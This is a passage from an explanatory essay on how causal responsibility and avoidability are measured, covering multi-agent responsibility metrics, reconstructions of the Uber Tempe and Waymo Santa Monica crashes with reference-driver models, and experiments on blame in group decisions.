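*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to movement in any direction, with continuous changes of speed. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, it removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options and scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down to make room and scores −0.1. In another test, where two agents' paths cross, slowing down scores 0.1 and speeding up scores −0.2. The agent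 that speeds up clears the way sooner, so a rule that blamed the faster agent would get this case wrong.

The 2025 paper connects its measure to avoidance potential. An agent scores 0 if nothing it could do would leave another agent a safe move, and George and colleagues present this as agreeing with Braham and van Hees. But this result agrees only with the stricter idea that an agent must have been able to change what happened. Suppose two agents close in on a third standing between them, and either would hit the third without the other's help. The third has no safe move, but both of the others score 0 because neither alone could have given it one. Braham and van Hees designed their condition to hold agents responsible in cases like this.

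George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) remove this fault in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing a whole group's moves with the expected ones. In a simulation of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them by the original measure and all seven by the group version, often jointly with a pedestrian. To identify which agents matter, they look for the smallest groups that restrict someone, and then for agents whose effect appears only once those groups are counted. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.93 or more with those based on Shapley values.

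They also ran random simulations with eight agents, 250 for each of three patterns of movement. The group version added most to the original when agents crossed a junction aggressively, and added less as the other agents got further from the agent they affected. The original measure therefore misses most in dense, aggressive traffic, which is where people would most want to use it.

None of these versions can represent the ice. On a dry road where both vehicles should brake, each vehicle that doesn't brake leaves the other vehicle with one safe option out of two, so it scores 0.5. But the measure classes every move as safe or unsafe, and the northbound vehicle's braking was neither, since it would have worked four times in ten. The measure also describes a single moment and ignores how the agents reached it. Its designers suggest using it to pick out incidents from large sets of traffic data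 for people to examine.

### Long sequences and partial information

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) considers agents who make a series of moves, each seeing only part of the situation, while chance affects what happens next. It builds on a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which is based on the smallest set of changes to the agents' moves that would have changed the outcome. An agent who could have changed the outcome with one different move has a degree of responsibility of 1. If another agent's move would also have had to change, the degree is a half.

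What an agent knew complicates this. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink, and the victim dies. On a well-known definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the other drink would have saved the victim if the assassin's move had stayed the same. But the assassin would have switched drinks. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome and shouldn't count as a cause.

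Their definition rules this out by requiring the whole set of changes, including any moves held fixed, to be as small as possible. It also records what each agent knew at each step. If an earlier change would have put an agent in a different position, the agent's actual move at that step can't be part of the cause, though changing that move may still be necessary to alter the outcome.

In a second example, an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Preventing the death requires changing both decisions, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives this assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1, so the measure makes the more determined assassin less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count the extra changes to an agent's own later moves, so both assassins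 get 1.

They tested these ideas on a card game for two teams of two. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. In one five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 minimal ways one team could have won. Which partner was more responsible depended on how they weighted these. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the first partner's degree of responsibility was 1 and the second's was a half. Counting each cause once made the two equal. Also including how many alternative cards would have worked, and how much each would have improved the score, made the second partner more responsible. Over 250 games, correcting the older definitions for the faults described above changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method.

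*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) addresses the related question of how an early action produces its effect. It separates the effect that passes through later agents' decisions from the effect that passes through the state of the environment, and tests this approach in settings including a simulator of sepsis treatment. A doctor's early decision might harm a patient directly or by leading a colleague to choose the wrong drug, and we may judge the doctor differently in the two cases.

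### Too many alternatives, and too little evidence

At the icy junction there are four groups to consider, counting the empty one. Each extra vehicle doubles the number, so 30 vehicles would form more than a billion groups. Mu and Najib show that a computer can work through the groups one at a time without much memory, but the number of groups stays the same. They also simplify the vehicles' options by assuming that each choice depends only on the current state. A vehicle that brakes because the other failed to slow down a moment ago fits their model only if the state records that failure.

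Longer sequences of decisions create more alternatives to check, even when there are few agents. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search that reduces this work by concentrating on promising changes and dropping any set of changes that contains a smaller one already known to work. In a ten-round version of the card game euchre, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas checking every possibility could take more than 10 billion. The experiment was still limited to sets of up to four changed moves.

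That search required information about how chance would have affected every alternative. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld this information, the computer had to average over ten guesses that fitted the record of the game. Its answers were within 0.25 of the true degrees in more than three-quarters of runs, but an error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing often didn't help, because the record was compatible with several accounts of what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, neither vehicle braked before the crash at the junction, so the record of their movements can't show whether either would have stopped if it had.

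## Crashes of automated cars: measuring whether a collision was avoidable

To judge whether a crash was avoidable, investigators reconstruct its last seconds from recordings, then calculate or simulate what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for example by braking earlier. Automated cars record a great deal, which makes the reconstruction easier. The answer still depends on assumptions about how quickly a driver should have responded and the moment from which that response time is measured.

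### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes but does not assign blame.

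| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not detected the woman | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects her and classes her as a vehicle | would have a clear view of her, 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | still looking down |
| 1.5 | finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | still looking down |
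| 1.2 | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the wheel |

Every time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and Uber had limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could increase.

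Those limits helped make the collision unavoidable. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Police estimated that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, so full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. Because braking force takes a fraction of a second to build up, the car might still have reached her at roughly 10 mph. Under Uber's limits, it would have reached her at about 35 mph.

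The operator had much more time. If she had taken 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), she would have needed about 58 metres to stop. She could therefore have noticed the woman as late as three seconds before impact and still stopped in time. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

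Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the dashboard video suggests. The woman becomes visible in the video just two seconds before impact, but in a police test, an officer driving the car spotted a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

Other people could have prevented the crash earlier:

| Who | Alternative | Probable effect |
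|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north | no collision there |
| Uber | leave Volvo's own emergency braking switched on | no collision in 17 of 20 simulated variants, and impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber | use software that expected people to cross anywhere | braking more than four seconds before impact, and no collision, in Uber's simulation |
| Uber | keep a second operator in the car, as it had until autumn 2017 | another person watching the road, though nobody simulated the effect |

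The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

On Braham and van Hees's account, whether Uber is responsible depends partly on what it had reason to believe about its operators. If it could have been certain that they would watch the road, switching off Volvo's system would have looked harmless, and leaving it on would not have had a higher avoidance potential. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the recordings. It therefore had good reason to expect that an operator might look away, and leaving the system on was the better option. (Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars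 interfered with each other, but they solved that problem after the crash.)

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

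The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gave more details in March. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, which a car doing 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

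Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* had reported Waymo's claim that the girl came from behind a double-parked vehicle. According to the NTSB, the SUV was waiting in the queue. The difference matters because a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is an obvious place for a child to get out.

The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and its investigation was still open in September 2026. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also examining whether the car drove cautiously enough.

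Waymo's comparison is about how well the car reacted. Neither the car nor the modeled human avoided hitting the girl, but the car hit her at 6 mph and the human would have hit her at 14. If both braked equally hard, at the rate Waymo's model assumes, the human would have had to start braking only a quarter of a second later to produce that gap. How much the comparison shows depends on how Waymo modeled the human.

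### How a reference driver works

A reference driver is a model of a competent driver that analysts put in the place of the real one. It needs a moment at which the hazard becomes recognisable, a response time, and a rule for braking or steering. If the driver only brakes, and the brakes work instantly, the distance needed to stop is:

speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 32 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7.5 m/s²:

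| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 1.0 s | 15 m | 15 m | stops 2 m short |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 15 m | hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph |
| 13 m/s (29 mph) | 1.5 s | 19.5 m | 11.3 m | stops about 1 m short |

An extra half-second turns an avoidable crash into an unavoidable one. Driving 5 mph slower makes it avoidable again.

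The half-second could also come from a disagreement about whether the hazard became recognisable when the pedestrian turned towards the road or when she stepped off the kerb. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure response time. It describes an approach that measures from when another road user begins to do something surprising, and models the response as a gradual build-up of evidence. But what is surprising depends on what the driver expected. A child running into the road should surprise a driver less outside a school than on a motorway.

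### The UN's models and Waymo's

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reports that the proposal for the regulation prohibited an active system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex provides two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict".

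| | UN performance model 1 | UN performance model 2 | NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a hazard when | a car in the next lane is more than 0.375 m from the lane's centre | predicted paths suggest a possible collision | another road user starts to behave surprisingly |
| Response | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s; brakes only if a collision is less than 2 s away | brakes in proportion to the risk | faster when the danger develops faster |
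| Maximum braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² as a precaution, 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent | 8.3 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 12.65 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ | 30 m/s³ |
| Can steer | no | no | yes |

The regulation also has a separate rule about cars that cut in. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turned that rule into a driver model that responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². This model starts braking 0.8 seconds sooner than model 1, so the same regulation can lead to quite different answers about which crashes a driver could have prevented.

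Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two models in the annex on 38 near-crashes from American roads. In each case, another car had cut in abruptly and the real driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction and replaced it with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

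Model 1 crashed in three of the events, all involving cars that cut in quickly. It usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of half a second. This is because it starts to respond only after the other car has drifted a fixed distance, and then takes the same time to respond however fast that car is moving. Model 2 never crashed, but it usually braked earlier than the real driver, by a median of 0.7 seconds. In one event it reacted to a car two lanes away.

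Choosing near-crashes favours the human drivers, since none of them had crashed. But only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this probably made little difference. The drivers were younger than average, with two-thirds of them under 35, and there is no reason to think they were especially careful. A model of a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well as they did. However, the test covers only one kind of manoeuvre, and 38 events are too few to estimate how often model 1 would fail on the road.

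If a model brakes too late, a regulator may class a preventable crash as unpreventable and approve a dangerous system. A model that brakes too early may lead the regulator to demand more from a car than any careful person could manage.

Waymo's researchers tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, report on 16 conflicts in which another road user did something unexpected and the car needed an emergency manoeuvre:

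| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

In three of the six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, it had not begun to brake or steer by the time of impact. The software did better mainly because it responded sooner. These results can't be compared with those for the UN models, because the tests used different kinds of events.

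### Where the alternative history begins

NIEON takes over only once a conflict has started. Until then, it follows the path and speed of Waymo's car. In one of the Chandler cases, this made NIEON's collision slightly more dangerous than the original one, because Waymo's car was travelling at the speed limit and the original driver had been travelling just below it.

The comparison for the Santa Monica crash likewise assumed an attentive human who was already driving at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks this leaves out the most important choice. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful driver would have slowed down because of the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. He notes that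 young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. He makes the same point in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* against companies that call a crash physically unavoidable.

A rough calculation with NIEON's braking figures supports Koopman. To slow from 17 to 6 mph, the taxi must have begun braking about 4.1 metres before it hit the girl. From 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it could have stopped in 3.6 metres. Waymo's imagined human began braking about 2.1 metres before impact, and could have stopped in 1.8 metres from 10 mph. So even a driver with slower reactions than the taxi could have avoided the girl by approaching at 10 mph.

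Scanlon and colleagues' results also show how much earlier choices matter. Their 16 conflicts came from a set of 36 potentially avoidable crashes in which Waymo's car had to respond to someone else's mistake. In the other 20, they found that the car avoided a collision without any emergency manoeuvre, for example because it had slowed down early enough. They state that NIEON doesn't measure this ability, and suggest that a second reference model could.

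As in Hughes's case, if the analysis starts earlier, almost any change would have prevented the crash. If the taxi had left the school five seconds later, the girl would have crossed before it arrived. Slowing to 10 mph might also have prevented the crash just by delaying the taxi. But a driver had a reason to slow down near the school, since a lower speed makes it easier to stop for any child who runs out, and no comparable reason to leave five seconds later.

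Olleja and colleagues describe a similar problem with the second UN model. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly, as cars often do, and two seconds later suddenly cuts in. The model may avoid a crash because it has already braked for the harmless drift. A careful human would have ignored the drift and might have been unable to avoid the crash, so the model's success would not be evidence that the human should have done better.

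Avoidance potential excludes lucky escapes because it compares options by what the agent had reason to believe beforehand. Driving slower than 17 mph near a school reduces the chance of hitting a child, so it scores higher. But 5 mph scores higher still, and not driving past the school scores highest. The formula doesn't set a speed at which a driver has done enough. That requires a judgement about which alternatives are eligible, and the "careful and competent" standard is an attempt at one.

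The law sometimes makes the judgement simpler. The speeding driver in the UK Supreme Court's example was at fault because he could have stopped in time at the legal limit. Waymo's car was travelling well below the legal limit, so anyone who thinks it was going too fast needs a standard other than that limit.

### What everyone else would have done

A simulation that changes one road user's behaviour also has to assume how the others would behave. Olleja and colleagues kept the other car on its original path whatever the driver model did. That assumption is reasonable if the other driver cuts in without looking, but less so if they would see the car behind them braking.

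The result of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash depends on this assumption. In the 17 variants without a collision, braking delayed the car just long enough for the woman to walk out of its path. In every variant, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, but about a second before the actual impact, she looked over her shoulder towards the car. If hard braking had made her stop or turn back, the car might still have hit her in some of those 17 variants. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. So 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% probability that Volvo's system would have saved her, especially since Volvo selected the variants to cover a range of speeds and angles, not according to how likely each one was.

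Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a car that avoids one collision by stopping suddenly or swerving into another lane could lead someone else to hit it. They leave this risk out because estimating it would require probabilities for how other people behave, the same probabilities that avoidance potential and Shapley shares need.

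### A human standard or a machine standard

Waymo's first argument for NIEON is that comparing the car with the people who actually crashed would set too low a standard. According to police reports, many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired. NIEON models a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The simulation also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and credits NIEON with whichever turned out best, an advantage that even an attentive human lacks.

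Engineers can also use a reference driver to test software before it goes on the road. Fatal crashes are so rare that it would take an enormous amount of driving to show from crash statistics alone that a new system was safer. A fixed model lets engineers repeat the same emergency with each version of the software. Scanlon and colleagues also cite a finding by Kalra and Groves that introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than humans would benefit society more than waiting until they are much safer.

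This is a good argument about when to allow the cars on the road, but it doesn't show that a particular crash was unavoidable. A fleet could save many lives and still have crashes that its operator could easily have prevented.

Comparing a machine with a human can also excuse failures that a better machine would have avoided. The Tempe crash is the clearest example, because the car already had a better system, the emergency braking that Volvo fitted at the factory. It would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, after the woman first became visible on the dashboard video but too late for many human drivers to do much. Uber might have called the crash unavoidable if the standard were an attentive human who could see no further than that camera, but the crash was probably avoidable by the standard of Volvo's system.

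Judging an automated car against the best available machine would be harsh if it made every company responsible whenever a rival's newest software could have done better. This standard is easier to defend when the company already had the better system and turned it off.

Waymo's tests require its software to do at least as well as NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario. The tests compare the number of collisions and the number whose predicted risk of serious injury reaches a set threshold, such as 1.5% for a child on foot. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the software to match NIEON every time, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three manoeuvres. A car could therefore pass the test and later have a crash that NIEON would have avoided.

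### Who chooses the driver

Waymo developed NIEON and also sets how quickly it responds. The model predicts a response time from how fast the danger develops, and Waymo can make all of the model's responses faster or slower by changing one number. Waymo has the model respond faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to cause serious injury. Waymo's staff also mark by hand when the surprising behaviour begins and ends in each type of conflict, following written guidelines.

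Waymo made the model stricter for pedestrians, which suggests that it didn't bias the comparison in its own favour. But its statement about Santa Monica gives the 14 mph figure without the response time used to calculate it. In the worked example above, half a second changed the verdict, so outsiders can't judge the figure without knowing how long the imagined driver took to respond and from what moment that time was measured. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

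The UN models are public, but it is still unclear why their parameters have the values they do. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources for the first model's parameters, though the Japanese car industry's association has published some background. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of the drafting papers, lists a January 2020 Japanese proposal for thresholds in cut-in tests and a July 2021 submission in which two international industry associations raised concerns about a proposed performance model.

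Guidance drafted for a newer UN regulation instead treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They may use several methods, and the guidance doesn't presume that any is better than the others. This avoids writing a flawed model into law, and it could allow a manufacturer to count a driver's caution before a conflict as well as reactions during one. It also gives the manufacturer more influence over the standard used to judge its cars. A regulator could limit that influence by asking whether the crash was avoidable under several response times and starting points. If it was avoidable under all of them, the result doesn't depend on which of those drivers the manufacturer chose.

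## Experiments on group decisions: how avoidability affects conduct and blame

Whether people think they can prevent a harm affects both what they do and how others judge them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 128 were placed in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members who took the money kept it whatever the others did, but if even one member took it, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time and could not communicate.

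All the subjects read a description of the gassing and watched a video of it before choosing. Laboratories had bred the mice for research but had no use for them and would otherwise have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some of them. The subjects learned this only afterwards.

Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who took it, so all the groups' mice died. The difference in rates is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment, with 481 people, found a larger difference. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single member who took the money cancelled the group's joint donation of €120. Some groups chose in turn, with each member knowing what the earlier ones had done.

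| Share who took the money | Alone | In groups, all at once | In groups, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, surprise second round | almost unchanged | 70.8% | 86.3% |

### Why people behaved worse in groups

Falk and colleagues attribute the difference to how likely people thought refusing the money was to save the mice. Suppose a woman would give up €50 to save them. Alone, she refuses the €10. In a group, refusing helps only if the other seven also refuse. If she thinks there is a 10% chance they will, refusing is worth €5 to her and costs €10, so she takes the money. The effect can spread, because each person who is likely to take the money gives the others less reason to refuse.

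The subjects were far too optimistic about the chance that all seven others would refuse. With 41.4% of people refusing, that chance was about 0.2%, yet about half of the subjects put it above 10%. At the actual odds, only someone who valued the eight mice at about €4,800 or more would have refused on this reasoning. In the charity experiment, people who learned that their group had destroyed its donation became more selfish in the second round, while those deciding alone hardly changed.

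The subjects who thought they had less chance of saving the mice were also more likely to take the money (a rank correlation of −0.54). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Falk and colleagues asked about the chance after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their answers to excuse themselves. Selfish people may also expect others to be selfish. In the charity experiment, 87 observers with nothing to excuse gave similar estimates, which is evidence against the first concern. Falk and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have taken the money because they didn't want to be the only one in the group to go without, which could instead explain the difference between the conditions.

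The group's choice has the same structure as the case of the two snipers, but with eight people, so taking the money has an avoidance potential of 0 and refusing has one of 1. A person deciding alone faces the same scores. People who cared only about not helping to cause a death would therefore have had no more reason to take the money in a group, and perhaps less, since eight mice were at stake instead of one. The increase in people taking the money makes sense only if many people care about whether they can prevent the outcome. If guaranteed prevention were also the right standard of responsibility, no one would be responsible for the deaths of the mice in any of the 16 groups, because no member could have made sure that the mice lived.

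Among people who put their chance of saving the mice at zero, 17.9% still refused the money, as did 3 out of 17 in the charity experiment. Falk and colleagues think they were following a moral rule regardless of the consequences, but these people may equally have wanted to avoid contributing to the harm. Results from the groups that chose in turn hint at the second explanation. Of the 87 people who could still save the donation, 28 took the money. Of the 153 who knew it was already gone, 145 did, so only 5% refused. Taking the money at that point could hardly help destroy the donation, so someone who only wanted to avoid contributing to the harm could take it. But the earlier figure of 3 out of 17 comes from too few people to show that the refusal rate really fell.

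Firing squads also suggest that people care whether they themselves caused a harm. Falk and colleagues mention that squad members often receive their guns at random, and that one gun is loaded with a blank. When several others are shooting, each member can already say that the prisoner would have died anyway. The blank adds almost nothing to that excuse, but it lets him hope that he didn't kill anyone.

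### Who pays after a vote

People might act on an excuse that they wouldn't accept from anyone else, so experiments on blame need separate treatment. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, measured blame by how much people would punish. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters decided, in turn and by majority, between giving every member of the group 5 points and giving themselves 9 points each and the receivers 1 each. A receiver could then pay one point to deduct up to seven from the voters, divided as the receiver liked. Receivers said in advance what they would deduct after each possible sequence of votes:

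| Votes, in order | Result | Deducted from first voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unequal, unequal, unequal | unequal | 1.50 | **1.85** | 0.86 |
| unequal, unequal, equal | unequal | 1.86 | **1.92** | 0.26 |
| unequal, equal, unequal | unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | **2.39** |
| equal, unequal, unequal | unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | **2.33** |
| unequal, equal, equal | equal | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
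| equal, unequal, equal | equal | 0.17 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| equal, equal, unequal | equal | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The figures in bold are for the decisive voter, whose vote completed the majority for the unequal split. On average, decisive voters lost 2.12 points, while others who voted for that split when the result was still open lost 1.72 (p = 0.032). But within single sequences, the difference is statistically significant only when the decisive voter came last.

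Receivers deducted about 2.4 points from a last voter who decided the vote for the unequal split, and 1.9 from a second voter who followed a first vote for it. The NESS test can't explain this difference, since it counts both voters as causes. Avoidance potential can't explain it either, because each voter was certain to be a cause if he voted for the unequal split and certain not to be if he voted against it. A better explanation is that the last voter knew the outcome depended on him. His vote raised the probability of the unequal split from 0 to 1, whereas the second voter couldn't be sure of stopping it, because the voter after him might have voted for it too. The difference favours a measure based on preventing the outcome, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, although Bartling and colleagues report no statistical test of this comparison.

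Guaranteed prevention matches the receivers' deductions less well. By this measure, nobody would be responsible for the unequal split in the first two rows of the table, because nobody could ever have ensured the equal one. Yet receivers deducted about four points in total in each of those rows, the same as in the next two.

When the unequal split won, the receivers punished the people who were responsible under Braham and van Hees's rule. Everyone who voted for that split helped to cause it and had a better option. Those who voted for the equal split lost only 0.15 points on average. But receivers also punished people who had not caused an unequal result. First and second voters who supported the unequal split and were outvoted still lost about 1.4 points. Third voters who chose the unequal split after the result was settled lost 0.86 points if that split had already won and 0.92 if it had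 already lost. By the NESS test, their vote was a cause only in the first case, but the receivers seem to have been punishing the selfish choice itself. When Bartling and colleagues compared single explanations, whether someone had voted for the unequal split while the result was open accounted for 25% of the variation in punishment, and whether the vote was decisive accounted for only 12%.

Some voters tried to get the unequal split without taking the blame for it. Bartling and colleagues asked each voter what they would do in every position. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when they voted last and had the deciding vote, nine voted against it when they were second and the first voter had supported it, presumably hoping that the third voter would pass it. A second voter in that position earned more by voting against the unequal split (7.75 points on average) than by voting for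 it (7.10). Under Braham and van Hees's rule, these nine voters would not be responsible for an unequal split that they wanted and expected others to pass. The receivers, who couldn't see anyone's motives, also let them off.

The finding about decisive voters may not be robust. In *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making*, Kraus (2023) repeated the vote with one split already selected as the default and with different ways of choosing who could vote. Decisive voters did not receive significantly more punishment, and punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. In *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, Caputo and Duch (2024) let one member choose which of three divisions the group would vote on, and also found weaker support for the original result. It is safer to conclude that people punish those who chose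 the harm than that they single out the decisive voter.

### Blame in a losing team

A vote gives every member the same power. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, used teams whose members had different roles, so that they could separate being a cause from being able to change the result. The team had four players and won only if C and D both succeeded at their tasks and at least one of A and B did. The first experiment asked 83 students in Jerusalem to blame each player on a seven-point scale after the team lost. The second asked 61 students in London to do so on a scale from 0 to 10. The average blame for A was:

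| Who failed | First experiment | Second experiment | Could A alone have changed the result? | Is A a cause by the NESS test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.55 | 5.75 | no | yes |
| Everyone but B | 4.46 | 3.69 | no | no |
| Everyone but C | 5.43 | 6.00 | no | yes |
| Only A and B | not tested | 6.95 | yes | yes |

The last two columns follow from the rules of the game. If A and B both fail, their failures together guarantee a loss, so A is a cause. If B succeeds, A's failure makes no difference, and the team loses because of the others.

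Students gave A a good deal of blame in each of the first three rows, even though A could not have changed the result in any of them. The NESS test fits these ratings better than a test of whether A could have changed the result, because blame fell when A stopped being a cause and didn't change significantly when C succeeded. Zultan and colleagues had expected C's success to increase A's blame, since it brought A one step closer to being able to win the game. Being able to change the result still mattered, because blame was highest when only A and B had failed.

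Neither idea explains why A got a blame rating of 3.69 out of 10 when B succeeded. Students seem to have given some blame just for failing. They also blamed C and D more than A and B when everyone failed. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways each player could have been decisive. C would have been decisive if D and either A or B had succeeded, while A would have been decisive only if C and D had succeeded and B had failed.

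These students judged failures rather than choices. Nobody told them what the players expected of one another, so the experiments test the causal condition in Braham and van Hees's account but not its probabilities.

### Credit for people who are hard to replace

People often defend selling arms or polluting by saying that someone else would have done it in their place. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked whether being replaceable lowers a person's responsibility. In their experiments, a village builds a ship with the help of one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In one example, the village has three other carpenters, three other blacksmiths and one other tailor, who may or may not be free to help.

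Their model scores each helper by the probability that the ship would not have been built without them. If each spare worker is free half of the time, the carpenter's three spares would all be busy with probability 1/8. The tailor has only one spare, who would be busy with probability 1/2, so the tailor is four times as important to the result. People gave more credit to helpers who were harder to replace. Over three experiments, their judgements fit the model well, and better than they fit models based only on what actually happened.

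Under avoidance potential, being replaceable does not excuse an agent. The carpenter and the tailor each helped to build the ship, and each could have avoided helping by staying at home, however many others were waiting to take their place. The result fits the idea that responsibility depends on how far a person could have prevented the outcome.

It is weaker evidence about blame. The ship always got built, so people were giving credit. Each experiment also had a version about physical objects, and the model fitted those judgements as well. Nobody holds an object morally responsible, so the question may have measured how important something was as a cause. (In each experiment, 50 people judged people and 50 judged objects. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, withdrew their earlier statement that they had assigned these people at random.)

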